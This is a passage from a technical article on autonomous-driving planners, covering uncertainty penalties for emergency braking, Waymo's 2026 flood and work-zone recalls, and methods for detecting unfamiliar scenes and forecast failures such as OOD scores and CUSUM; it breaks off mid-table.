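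A smaller weight would make emergency braking cheaper. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 30 m apart, when the leader brakes at 6.5 m/s². The car behind can start to brake one second later. The outcomes below follow from the equations of motion, while the predicted costs and uncertainties are invented for illustration:

| Braking of the car behind | Outcome | Driving cost | Excess | Total, $\lambda=0.5$ | Total, $\lambda=0.25$ | Total, $\lambda=0.1$ |
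|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hits leader at 71 km/h | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 m/s² | Hits leader at 55 km/h | 0.7 | 0 | **0.70** | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 m/s² | Hits leader at 35 km/h | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 | **0.65** | 0.56 |
| 6.5 m/s² | Stops 5 m behind | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 0.70 | **0.40** |

The speeds in the second column are relative to the leader, and bold marks the policy's choice. With the two larger weights, the policy brakes, but too gently to avoid the crash. It brakes fully only if the weight is below about 0.21.

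Such a small weight would let the policy exploit the model again. In the earlier example with 100 unfamiliar actions, the lowest predicted cost among them was 0.25, which was falsely low, compared with 0.8 for the familiar action. If that unfamiliar action has an excess of 1.5, the penalty prevents the wrong choice only when the weight is above about 0.37, so no single weight gives the right answer in both examples.

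The forward model might not need examples of full braking if it can generalise from gentler braking. Its uncertainty would then stay low despite the scarce data, and the policy would be free to brake. But the small braking networks from the earlier example disagreed beyond the recorded range, and when trained with weight decay, they agreed on a deceleration that the tyres can't achieve. If the models agree on such an error, the penalty allows full braking, but the policy might start braking too late. The error does less harm when the leader is already braking hard, because the car should then brake at once whatever the exact stopping distance.

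A policy can fail to learn full braking even without a penalty, because training minimises the average cost over starting states. If one starting state in 10,000 requires full braking, and braking lowers the cost there by 0.7, the average cost falls by only 0.00007.

The argument therefore holds when an action's excess uncertainty is large compared with the cost it saves. Whether this is true of full braking in a real driving model has to be tested. MPUR's success rates don't show whether it is, because they combine emergencies with ordinary traffic.

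### When the car ahead brakes suddenly

Sobal and colleagues tested an emergency in a scene they designed by hand. The tested car cruises on a motorway between two others, and the car in front suddenly brakes. Only one of the four planners reacted in time: the search that forecasts the surrounding traffic separately and then moves the car through the forecast with known equations of motion. The 2019 policy, the improved policy and the other search all failed.

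Sobal and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that a driver braking in an emergency won't respond to the car behind, so a forecast that doesn't depend on that car is appropriate. One that does could be misleading. If causal confusion makes the forward model predict that a car will slow down whenever the one following it brakes, full braking will look less useful than it is.

The second suggested reason is that a policy trained on many situations tends to become a smooth function that can't produce extreme actions. A search works out each action afresh and doesn't have this limitation. When comparing the planners' actions, Sobal and colleagues followed a 2019 procedure that limits each normalised action to between −3 and 3. If the same limit applied when the cars drove, and one normalised unit was 1.5 m/s² around a mean of zero, no planner could have braked harder than 4.5 m/s².

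The two searches are the closest comparison, but they differed in several ways:

| | Search that failed | Search that reacted in time |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic forecast | Depends on the car | Ignores the car |
| Feedback for improving the plan | Through the traffic network | Through the equations of motion |
| Length of plan | 2 s | 3 s |
| Improvements per plan | 11 | 27 |
| Weight of proximity against lane cost | About 3 to 1 | About 30 to 1 |

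The longer plan alone could explain the result, since only that plan extends far enough to include a crash 2.5 seconds away. The test can't show the cause because it covers a single scene and there are so many differences.

It also provides little evidence about the uncertainty penalty. The 2019 policy had been trained with the penalty and failed, but the unsuccessful search didn't use the penalty, so leaving it out was not enough to make a planner brake in time. A direct test would be to train the same policy with and without the penalty and compare the two versions in many emergencies.

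### Equations for the car's own motion

Three of the four planners in this test used known equations for the car's motion, and two of those three still failed. The equations therefore don't guarantee good emergency braking, although they did reduce crashes in ordinary traffic. They also weaken the argument against the penalty, because a network no longer has to learn from rare examples how braking slows the car, which should lower the uncertainty of full braking.

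Some uncertainty remains because the grip of the tyres varies. On a level road, the shortest stopping distance from speed $v$ is

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

From 25 m/s, the braking distance is 46 m for a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.7 and 80 m for a $\mu$ of 0.4, which is a possible value on a wet road. A planner that uses the formula has to estimate only $\mu$, whereas a network has to learn the whole relation between pedal and speed. The equations don't predict whether the car behind will stop in time.

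### Disturbed trajectories

Developers can also change the recordings. In an early example from Waymo, *ChauffeurNet* (2019), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale found that plain imitation was inadequate for complex driving even with 30 million examples. They therefore disturbed the recorded trajectories to put the car in positions the human driver had never reached, and trained the policy to return smoothly to the original path. Some of the disturbed trajectories hit other cars or left the road, so the researchers added training terms that penalised these outcomes to keep the policy from simply learning to copy them.

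For instance, a developer could move the car half a metre sideways at one moment in a recording and connect that position to the driver's actual position a few seconds later. This gives the policy an example of a recovery without anyone driving badly. The technique addresses the compounding errors of imitation, and the more recent recovery training by Gao and colleagues developed from it.

The method is less suited to emergency braking. Moving the car 15 m closer to the car ahead creates a dangerous scene, but a smooth return to the recorded path may not be the right way out of it. The other cars also stay on their recorded paths, so a forward model can't learn from the altered example how a driver behind would react to a sudden stop. Yang and colleagues added simulated clips with random steering and speeds to ReSim's training data. These clips cover more unusual actions, but the simulator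 determines how the other drivers respond.

### Using uncertainty to choose what to learn next

Uncertainty can also guide the choice of training data. A penalty steers the policy away from unfamiliar situations, whereas *Uncertainty-Guided Never-Ending Learning to Drive* (Lai, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2024) keeps the driving videos on which its models are most uncertain.

The videos come from YouTube, so there is no record of what the driver did. Five networks infer the car's motion from successive images. Their average gives the path that the policy learns to copy, and their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. The policy sees each batch of video only once, but a memory of fixed size keeps the most uncertain examples for further training. After $n$ batches, the training loss is

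$$L=\frac1n\,L_{\text{new}}+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)L_{\text{memory}}$$

By the tenth batch, the memory has 90% of the weight. In the smallest version, it holds just 3,000 images, so unusual scenes can strongly influence the policy.

High disagreement can also mean that the inferred path is wrong. Lai and colleagues therefore discard images on which the networks have very low confidence, and replace each point of an uncertain path with the average of its neighbours, three on either side. This smoothing understates sudden braking in an emergency. If a car travelling at constant speed abruptly brakes at 6 m/s², the smoothed path shows only 3 m/s² at the moment braking starts.

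After training on ten cities in turn with the smallest memory, the policy had an average displacement error of 0.66 m, compared with 0.76 m for the best of three other methods. After ten million web images, the errors were 1.13 m and 1.18 m, respectively. For the web test, Lai and colleagues averaged the errors within groups of similar steering and speed, then across the groups, so that ordinary driving wouldn't outweigh less common situations. They also report that selecting examples by uncertainty worked better than selecting them at random.

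These are mostly open-loop results, and displacement error is a poor guide to how well a policy drives. None of them measures emergency braking. Selection can also find only actions that someone has filmed. If no driver in ten million images makes a full stop from 25 m/s, the memory can't contain one, so deliberate hard stops on a test track would still be useful.

### Recorded and generated rare scenes

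Another option is to collect rare scenes on purpose. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes Waymo's dataset for end-to-end driving, 4,021 segments with situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. In part of the data, people rated several possible trajectories, and a policy scores well if its plan is close to one they rated highly.

The ratings correct a weakness of displacement error. Suppose the recorded driver swerved around an obstacle and a policy plans to stop in front of it. The two trajectories are far apart, but both may be good, and raters can give credit for either. The ratings are still opinions about what would have happened. Each segment shows the outcome of only one action, so the dataset gives a forward model many unfamiliar scenes but few unfamiliar actions.

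Engineers could fill the gap with generated scenes instead of waiting for such events. In February 2026, Waymo announced its World Model, which is built on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a wide variety of videos. The training data therefore include floods, fires and animals that Waymo's own cars may never have encountered. After further training, the model can generate lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather with a text prompt, rearrange the road and other road users, or make the car take a different route from the recorded one.

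That last option matters most for rare actions. Waymo's example is testing whether its car could safely have driven on instead of yielding. Waymo says the images stay realistic and consistent even when the new route is far from the recorded one. But a model that produces realistic images of a flooded street may still be wrong about when a car loses its grip or starts to float, or how hard the driver behind will brake. Waymo published neither benchmark results nor an independent evaluation with the announcement, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. The examples show what the model can depict, but how much it improves driving remains unknown.

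A generated scene may be more useful if it starts from a real failure. The DoNews column *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026) describes World Engine, a system from the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and Tsinghua University. The system finds dangerous moments in driving logs, rebuilds them as interactive scenes and varies the traffic, so that a policy can train on many versions of each event. The column also describes research on a "seesaw effect", in which safety training improves a policy in some scenes and makes it worse in others. Any fix for a rare scene therefore needs to be tested on ordinary driving too.

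### Flooded roads and closed lanes

Two months after the announcement with the generated flood, a real flood swept away an empty Waymo car in San Antonio. Waymo described the incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. On 20 April 2026, the car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and continued.

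In May, Waymo recalled the software on 3,791 vehicles. That figure includes every vehicle with the affected software, not just those that had driven into water. The interim remedy changed the maps and kept the cars away from faster roads where flooding was likely, but it did not train them to respond to a flooded road.

The car had recognised the hazard, so it didn't simply fail to notice an unfamiliar scene. Slowing down without stopping resembles the middle rows of the braking table, where the policy responds to a danger but not strongly enough, though the resemblance may be superficial. The forecast could have been too optimistic about the water, or the planner could have given too little weight to a danger that was forecast correctly. A fixed rule might also have determined the car's response. Waymo left the field for the cause empty, and the form contains nothing about forward models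 or uncertainty penalties. It also doesn't connect the incident with the World Model, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the recalled software had been trained on generated floods.

A penalty that makes a car stop whenever water is unfamiliar would block traffic on passable roads. In early May, a Waymo car in Austin blocked traffic at a wet stretch of road, apparently because of the water, while witnesses saw drivers in the next lane pass without trouble, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. A useful forecast therefore has to distinguish deep water from shallow.

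The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed work zones on freeways and continue at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In six, all in Phoenix, cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them. In the other seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the cars in these seven events may have failed to recognise the work zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards.

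These faults would need different remedies. A car that doesn't recognise the closure needs better perception or an alarm for unfamiliar scenes. If the car recognises the closure but ranks another hazard as worse, the error may lie in the forecast, the penalties assigned to outcomes or the rules for ranking dangers, and training on more pictures of cones may not help. The report doesn't give the number of events of each kind.

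Thirteen events is a small number for a company that provides more than half a million trips a week, but twelve of them happened on two days. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same unusual site, so failures can cluster even when the average error rate is low.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The update helped the car recognize work zones, ranked them higher among hazards and made the car slow down if it might already be inside one. The car doesn't need to be certain about the scene to slow down, and slowing down is a familiar action.

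Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that after the update, the cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 more times between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Three of these entries happened after Waymo restricted the cars' operation on 6 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving across the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. When Waymo announced another recall on 20 November, it was still working on a remedy for the entries into closed lanes.

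## Detecting an unfamiliar scene before the outcome is known

A car that drives past the signs closing a ramp could benefit from an alarm for unfamiliar scenes. The alarm has to go off before anyone can compare the forecast with the outcome, so it needs a score the car can calculate from what it has already observed.

### Improbable inputs and wrong forecasts

Suppose a car passes a billboard shaped like a giant shoe. The recordings contain hardly any images like it, but the forecast is right because the traffic moves as usual. A minute later, at an ordinary junction, another driver signals left but turns right. The forecast is wrong, even though the recordings contain thousands of scenes like this one.

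The alarm should go off for every out-of-distribution (OOD) input if failure is defined by the input, or whenever the forecast will be further than a set limit from the actual outcome if failure is defined by the error. The billboard is a failure only under the input-based definition, and the junction only under the error-based one.

Malinin, Band and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shifts* that a forecaster's uncertainty should be higher when its errors are larger. A forecaster may do well on some unfamiliar scenes and badly on familiar ones that are under-represented in its training data, so sorting scenes into familiar and unfamiliar may not separate good forecasts from bad ones.

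Large errors are also common on familiar data. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested two forecasters on three datasets and found that the errors fell into a low group and a high group. The high group made up 6–19% of errors on NGSIM, a set of American motorway recordings, and 33–40% on nuScenes. In one drive they examined, the number of road users, their speeds and the look of the map hardly changed when the errors moved from one group to the other. A check based only on the scene could therefore miss large errors in the forecasts the planner acts on.

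There is still reason to monitor the input. In *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) point out that a scene unlike the training data calls for caution even when the forecaster's estimated uncertainty is low. They therefore calculate one score for unfamiliarity and another for the expected error.

### Ten ranked forecasts

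Suppose a score ranks ten forecasts from the most uncertain to the least uncertain, and four of them are for unfamiliar scenes:

| Rank | Scene | Error (m) | Average error after replacing forecasts up to this rank (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfamiliar | 4.0 | 1.60 |
| 2 | Familiar | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Familiar | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Unfamiliar | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Familiar | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 6 | Familiar | 1.5 | 0.25 |
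| 7 | Unfamiliar | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 8 | Familiar | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 9 | Unfamiliar | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 10 | Familiar | 0.5 | 0 |

An alarm that flags the four most uncertain forecasts catches two of the four unfamiliar scenes. It also goes off in two of the six familiar scenes, so its false-alarm rate is 33%. Lowering the threshold until the alarm catches all four unfamiliar scenes raises the false-alarm rate to 83%.

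The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of unfamiliar scenes caught against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar scene has a higher score than a random familiar one. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the unfamiliar scene has the higher score in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 54%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

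An error-retention curve shows how well the uncertainty score ranks forecasts by their error. Malinin and colleagues replace the forecasts with the true outcomes, starting with the most uncertain, as if a human expert had taken over those cases. After each replacement they recalculate the average error over the whole set, as in the last column. The area under this curve is 0.59 m in the example. Replacing the forecasts with the largest true errors first would give 0.55 m, and a random order would give 1.0 m on average, which is half the initial error of 2.0 m.

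This score therefore ranks errors almost perfectly but recognises unfamiliar scenes hardly better than guessing. One of the two false alarms was for the forecast with the largest error.

The area under a retention curve shrinks when the forecasts improve, even if the ranking gets no better. So Malinin and colleagues also set a limit for acceptable error and test how well the uncertainty predicts which forecasts fall within it.

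None of these measures accounts for how rare unfamiliar scenes are. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and an alarm goes off for 90% of unfamiliar scenes and 1% of familiar ones. Only about 8% of its alarms would be for unfamiliar scenes. With ten checks per second, the car would get a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

### Distance, density, disagreement and estimated error

A typical forecaster has an encoder, which turns the scene into a list of numbers called features, and a decoder, which turns the features into trajectories. Several scores use the features directly. To measure feature distance, a developer runs the training data through the encoder and stores the mean $\mu_c$ of each class or cluster $c$, together with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary around those means. For a new input, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

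$$D^2(x)=\min_c\,\big(e(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(e(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

where $e(x)$ stands for the features. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A scene 2 units from the mean in the first feature has $D^2=1$, but a scene 2 units away in the second has $D^2=16$, because the training data hardly vary in that direction. While driving, the car needs only the forecaster's usual pass and a small matrix calculation.

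A density score estimates how probable the features are. Wiederer and colleagues fitted a mixture of six normal distributions to the 128 features of each road user in the training data. Their score is

$$-\log\sum_{c=1}^{6}\phi_c\,\mathcal N(h\mid\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$$

where $h$ is the list of features and $\phi_c$ is the weight of each distribution. With only one distribution, this would rank scenes in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance. The calculation takes 0.05 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

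Measuring ensemble disagreement requires running every model, whereas the two scores of Wiederer and colleagues together add only 5% to the computing time of a single forecaster. Their second score comes from a small network that learns to predict from the features how large the forecaster's error will be. This score suits the error-based definition, but the network learns only from errors on familiar scenes.

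Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that these scores don't measure whether an input is foreign. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 54%, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Larger networks learn more such differences, but the improvement with size is slow. On a difficult set of foreign images, no score based on the features of even the largest network they tested could reduce the error to 5%.

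A forecaster can have the same problem before it calculates any features. The forecaster Wiederer and colleagues use receives the positions and motion of road users and a map of the lanes. Those inputs prevent a false alarm over the giant shoe, but they also prevent a warning about standing water.

Familiar inputs can also produce high uncertainty. Some familiar photographs show several objects, so a classifier is rightly uncertain about which label to choose. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. In driving, a busy but familiar merge could be mistaken for an unfamiliar scene in the same way. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to avoid this mistake, but when Li and colleagues tested an approximately Bayesian classifier, detection got worse as the familiar training data grew. The extra data reduced uncertainty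 about the model's weights without making the unfamiliar images any more familiar.

These experiments used image and text classifiers, so they don't show how well the scores work in traffic.

### The Shifts benchmark

Malinin and colleagues built their benchmark to test robustness and uncertainty. Its driving part has 600,000 ten-second scenes recorded by cars from the Russian technology company Yandex. A forecaster predicts the traffic in the last five seconds of each scene from the first five. The standard training set has 388,406 scenes from Moscow, all without rain or snow. The final test combines 26,865 scenes of the same kind with 9,939 from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some in rain, sleet or snow.

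The baseline was an adapted version of robust imitative planning. With an ensemble of five models, its average displacement error, weighted by the confidence in each trajectory, was 1.03 m on familiar scenes and 1.30 m on shifted ones. But using its uncertainty to detect shifted scenes gave an AUROC of only 52%. Malinin and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may be high in both groups because the future is so unpredictable in each.

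The same uncertainty was useful for ranking errors. The ensemble's area under the retention curve was 0.258 m, compared with about 0.54 m for a random order and 0.293 m for a single model. The ensemble's gain over the single model came partly from more accurate forecasts and partly from somewhat better ranking of errors.

Wiederer and colleagues later tested several scores on a single, more accurate forecaster. The retention area in this table covers familiar and shifted scenes together:

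| Score | AUROC for shifted scenes | Retention area (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the features | 56.8% | 0.440 |
| Average confidence in the trajectories | 54.6% | 0.440 |
| Gaussian process on the features | 52.6% | 0.265 |
| Learned error estimate | 52.3% | 0.232 |
| Likelihood under the forecast distribution | 50.3% | 0.244 |
| Random order | 50% | 0.536 |
| Perfect score | 100% | 0.190 |

The density score detects shifted scenes best but ties for worst at ranking forecasts by error. The learned error estimate ranks them almost perfectly but barely detects the shift. A developer who chose the score with the highest AUROC for detecting shift would therefore pick one of the two least useful for deciding which forecasts to distrust.

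The learned estimate also worked almost as well in the new cities as on familiar scenes, although it had trained only on Moscow traffic. Its retention area was 43% of the random value on familiar scenes and 44% on shifted ones. But the shift on this benchmark is fairly mild. The forecaster's average error rose by only about 20%, from 1.03 m to 1.23 m, so the result may not extend to a flooded road or a closed lane.

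### Forecasting the past

In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita and colleagues score a scene by the size of a gradient, which measures how much a small change inside the network would change the loss. The usual forecasting loss requires the true future, which the car doesn't know yet, so they instead have the network forecast the second half of the observed past from the first half.

On the Shifts data, the car has observed another vehicle for 25 time steps, or five seconds. The method works as follows:

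1. It splits the observed path into the first 12 steps and the last 13, then stretches each part to 25 steps by interpolation, because the existing network expects that length.
2. The forecaster's encoder turns the first part and the surrounding scene into features. Its weights stay fixed, so the ordinary forecasts don't change.
3. A new decoder predicts the second part as a mixture of normal distributions. It learns this task in advance from the training recordings.
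4. While the car is driving, the method compares this prediction with the path the vehicle actually took and calculates the loss $\mathcal L_{\text{past}}$.

The score is the length of the gradient with respect to $h_L$, the input to the decoder's last layer:

$$S=\lVert\nabla_{h_L}\mathcal L_{\text{past}}\rVert_2$$

De Vita and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how much the network's internal description of the scene would have to change to fit what happened. They expect a larger change in unfamiliar scenes.

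A simplified case shows how the gradient can contain information that the loss doesn't. Suppose the last layer predicts one position $\mu=w\cdot h_L$ with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, and the true position is $y$. Leaving out a constant, the loss and the length of its gradient are

$$\mathcal L=\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma,\qquad \lVert\nabla_{h_L}\mathcal L\rVert=\frac{|y-\mu|}{\sigma^2}\,\lVert w\rVert$$

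With $\lVert w\rVert=1$, if the network predicts a spread of $\sigma=1$ m and misses by 1 m, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is 1. If it predicts a narrower spread of 0.5 m and misses by 0.77 m, the loss is also about 0.5, but the gradient is 3.1. A confident prediction that misses therefore produces an especially large gradient. In a familiar but chaotic scene, the network can predict a wide spread, which keeps the gradient small. The real score also includes the gradient through the predicted spread, so this can only be part of the explanation.

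On Shifts, the choice of task and gradient made a large difference to the AUROC:

| Task for the new network | Loss | Gradient, last layer | Gradient, features | Gradient, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the whole path | 50.0% | 50.6% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| Fill in random gaps | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% | 57.5% |
| Forecast the second half | 51.0% | 71.3% | 60.2% | 58.7% |

The loss is useless with all three tasks. Only one of the twelve combinations gets above 61%, so the method depends heavily on one design.

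De Vita and colleagues also tested the score on the first Argoverse dataset and in Highway, a simple driving simulator. For Argoverse, they removed all right turns, all left turns or all fast trajectories from the training data, then treated the removed examples as unfamiliar. The older scores came from standard methods for finding outliers among the encoder's features. In Highway, the detector trained on 10,000 crash-free episodes driven by a learned policy. The test used 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a crash, and took the score one second before impact. The AUROC in each test was:

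| Test | Best other score | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts, new cities and weather | 56.8% | 71.0% |
| Argoverse, right turns removed | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Argoverse, left turns removed | 55.2% | 70.3% |
| Argoverse, fast trajectories removed | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| Highway, merge | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Highway, intersection | 67.9% | 96.1% |
| Highway, roundabout | 91.1% | 95.8% |

The Argoverse results are weaker than they look because the unfamiliar examples often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of what the method predicts, and the results varied noticeably between runs. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training went badly after they removed so much of the data. A developer has to decide in advance whether large or small gradients should signal an unfamiliar scene, and the wrong choice makes the detector worse than guessing.

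The simulator results are more stable, and calculating the score takes only 3–4 milliseconds. But half of the test episodes ended in a crash, while crashes on real roads are so rare that false alarms could outnumber justified ones. A one-second warning is also short, because a car at 25 m/s travels 25 m in that time and needs 46 m to stop even on a road with good grip.

A score based on the past also can't detect an event before it begins. For example, a driver who signals left but turns right looks normal until the turn starts. De Vita and colleagues report AUROC but no retention curves, so it is unclear whether their score ranks forecast errors as well as Wiederer and colleagues' learned estimate.

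### When foreign images look more probable

Another approach is to train a generative model to estimate the density $p(x)$ of the raw input, and to raise an alarm when the density is low. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can fail badly. They trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the density of other images in bits per dimension. A lower number means a higher density. CIFAR-10 photographs not used in training averaged 3.46 bits, but photographs of house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of about $2^{3300}$ in density. Two other types of generative model also gave the house numbers a higher density.

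A normal distribution in many dimensions shows how this is possible. Suppose a familiar image consists of 3,072 independent numbers, each from a standard normal distribution. The log-density is then a constant minus half the sum of their squares. In familiar images, this sum is rarely more than about 200 away from 3,072. An image of all zeros has a sum of 0, so it has the highest possible density, yet it practically never occurs. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute their result to similar causes, namely the averages and variances of the two sets of images and the curvature of the model's density.

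The example also suggests raising the alarm when the density is unusually high as well as when it is unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, tested whether the density was typical of familiar data, and detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) gives a different explanation, that generative models assign higher densities to simpler images. The paper corrects the score for complexity and reports results comparable to or better than those of the best methods of the time. Without the uncertainty penalty, Henaff and colleagues' forward model predicted black pictures, which are about as simple as pictures get, so an uncorrected density score might rate them as very probable.

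Even a perfect estimate of $p(x)$ isn't quite the right quantity. The best score would compare how probable the input is among foreign data and among familiar data:

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{foreign})}{p(x\mid\text{familiar})}$$

Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar inputs from a normal distribution around 0 and foreign ones from a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The inputs −2 and 2 have the same density among familiar data, so they get the same density score. But at 2 the foreign density is about seven times the familiar density, while at −2 it is about 400 times lower. Scoring inputs by the ratio of the two densities gives an AUROC of 92%, compared with 86% for the familiar density alone. However, a developer can only use the ratio if they know what the foreign inputs will look like.

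### No detector for every shift

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a detector can get close to the best possible performance given enough familiar data. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved that in several settings no learning method can guarantee this. A guarantee is possible only if the possible distributions and the available detectors meet special conditions.

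Unfamiliar scenes are hard to detect when they overlap with familiar ones. Suppose 2% of drivers at junctions in the home city fail to give way, compared with 30% in a new city, and the scenes are otherwise the same. Every scene in the new city could also have occurred at home. The best possible detector for single scenes flags every failure to give way, and its AUROC is 64%. More training data can't improve on that, although the difference between the cities would become obvious over many junctions. Some of the low scores on Shifts may have the same cause, since many scenes in Tel Aviv could equally well have happened in Moscow.

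Fang and colleagues note that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Uniform learnability requires one amount of data to be enough in every case. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several negative results become positive under a weaker requirement, non-uniform learnability, which lets the amount depend on the case. However, a developer may not know how much data a particular road needs.

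The practical alternative is to choose which shifts to detect and collect examples of them. Li and colleagues tested this by training a classifier with an extra class for foreign images, with cups and skyscrapers as examples. It then recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice, which were more like porcupines, one of its familiar classes. A similar method, outlier exposure, trains the network to be uncertain about chosen foreign images. It improved detection on most of their tests but reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. A detector trained on flooded streets might therefore recognise other floods but miss an elephant, and the same training could make the network worse at handling ordinary rain.

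## Detecting failure from errors as they accumulate

A driving system can also detect failure by measuring its forecast errors. A few seconds after predicting another car's path, it can compare the prediction with the path the car took. This method needs no examples of unfamiliar situations such as floods or elephants, because it checks only whether the forecasts were accurate. But its evidence arrives later than a score computed from a single scene.

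The delay depends on the length of the forecast. A typical nuScenes forecast covers 12 frames, or six seconds, and its average displacement error can't be computed in full until those six seconds have passed. The car could check only the first second of each forecast, but most errors are still small by then. In the earlier example, where the leader braked at 3 m/s², the forecast was off by 1.5 m after one second and 13.5 m after three.

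### Adding up the errors

One bad forecast is weak evidence that a forecaster is failing, since even a good one sometimes makes a large error. Quickest change detection is a branch of statistics for detecting a change in a stream of measurements as soon as possible. In driving, the forecast errors follow a distribution $f$ until an unknown moment and a different distribution $g$ afterward. The detection delay is the number of steps from the change to the alarm. The mean time to false alarm is the average number of steps until the alarm goes off when nothing has changed. A higher alarm threshold lengthens both, so reducing false alarms slows detection.

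The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For each new error $e_t$ it updates a running total:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-k)$$

The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $b$. With $k=1.5$ and $b=3$, five errors could give:

| Step | Error | Error − 1.5 | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 3.9 |

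The alarm goes off at the fifth step, although no single error exceeds 3. The lower limit of zero keeps a long stretch of good forecasts from delaying the alarm when forecasts later fail. Without this limit, 100 errors of 0.5 would bring the total to −100, and it would then take 69 errors of 3.0, instead of two, to set off the alarm.

The optimal version of CUSUM replaces $e_t-k$ with the logarithm of $g(e_t)/f(e_t)$, which measures how much better the error fits the changed distribution than the familiar one. If familiar errors are normally distributed around 1 m and changed errors around 2 m, both with a standard deviation of 1 m, this logarithm equals $e_t-1.5$.

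Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, restate the main theorem. Among all methods with the same limit on false alarms, this version has the shortest delay, averaged over chance but for the worst moment and history of the change. A threshold of $b=\ln(1/\alpha)$ keeps the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ per step, and for high thresholds the delay is about

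$$\frac{b}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,f)}$$

In the example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the denominator is 0.5, so a threshold of 3 gives a delay of about 6 steps. That threshold guarantees an average of at least 20 steps between false alarms. At ten errors per second, limiting false alarms to an average of at most one an hour requires a threshold of 10.5, which raises the delay to about 21 steps, or 2.1 seconds. The guaranteed time between false alarms is then 1,800 times as long, while the delay is 3.5 times as long.

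The theorem assumes independent errors and known, unchanging distributions $f$ and $g$. The errors of forecasts made at successive frames are not independent, because two 12-frame forecasts made one frame apart share 11 frames.

### Tests on forecast errors

Guo and colleagues describe their work as the first to apply quickest change detection to several real-world datasets of forecast trajectories. They ran the forecasters GRIP++ and FQA on NGSIM, nuScenes and ApolloScape, which was recorded in dense Chinese city traffic. They slightly altered one frame of another car's observed path, within physically plausible limits, to create unfamiliar scenes with a known starting time. The alterations were hard for a person to notice but increased the average displacement error by 149%.

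In one run, the alterations began at step 490 and the total reached its threshold of 7 at step 504. In a larger comparison on ApolloScape, all the methods had the same mean time to false alarm:

| Method | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|
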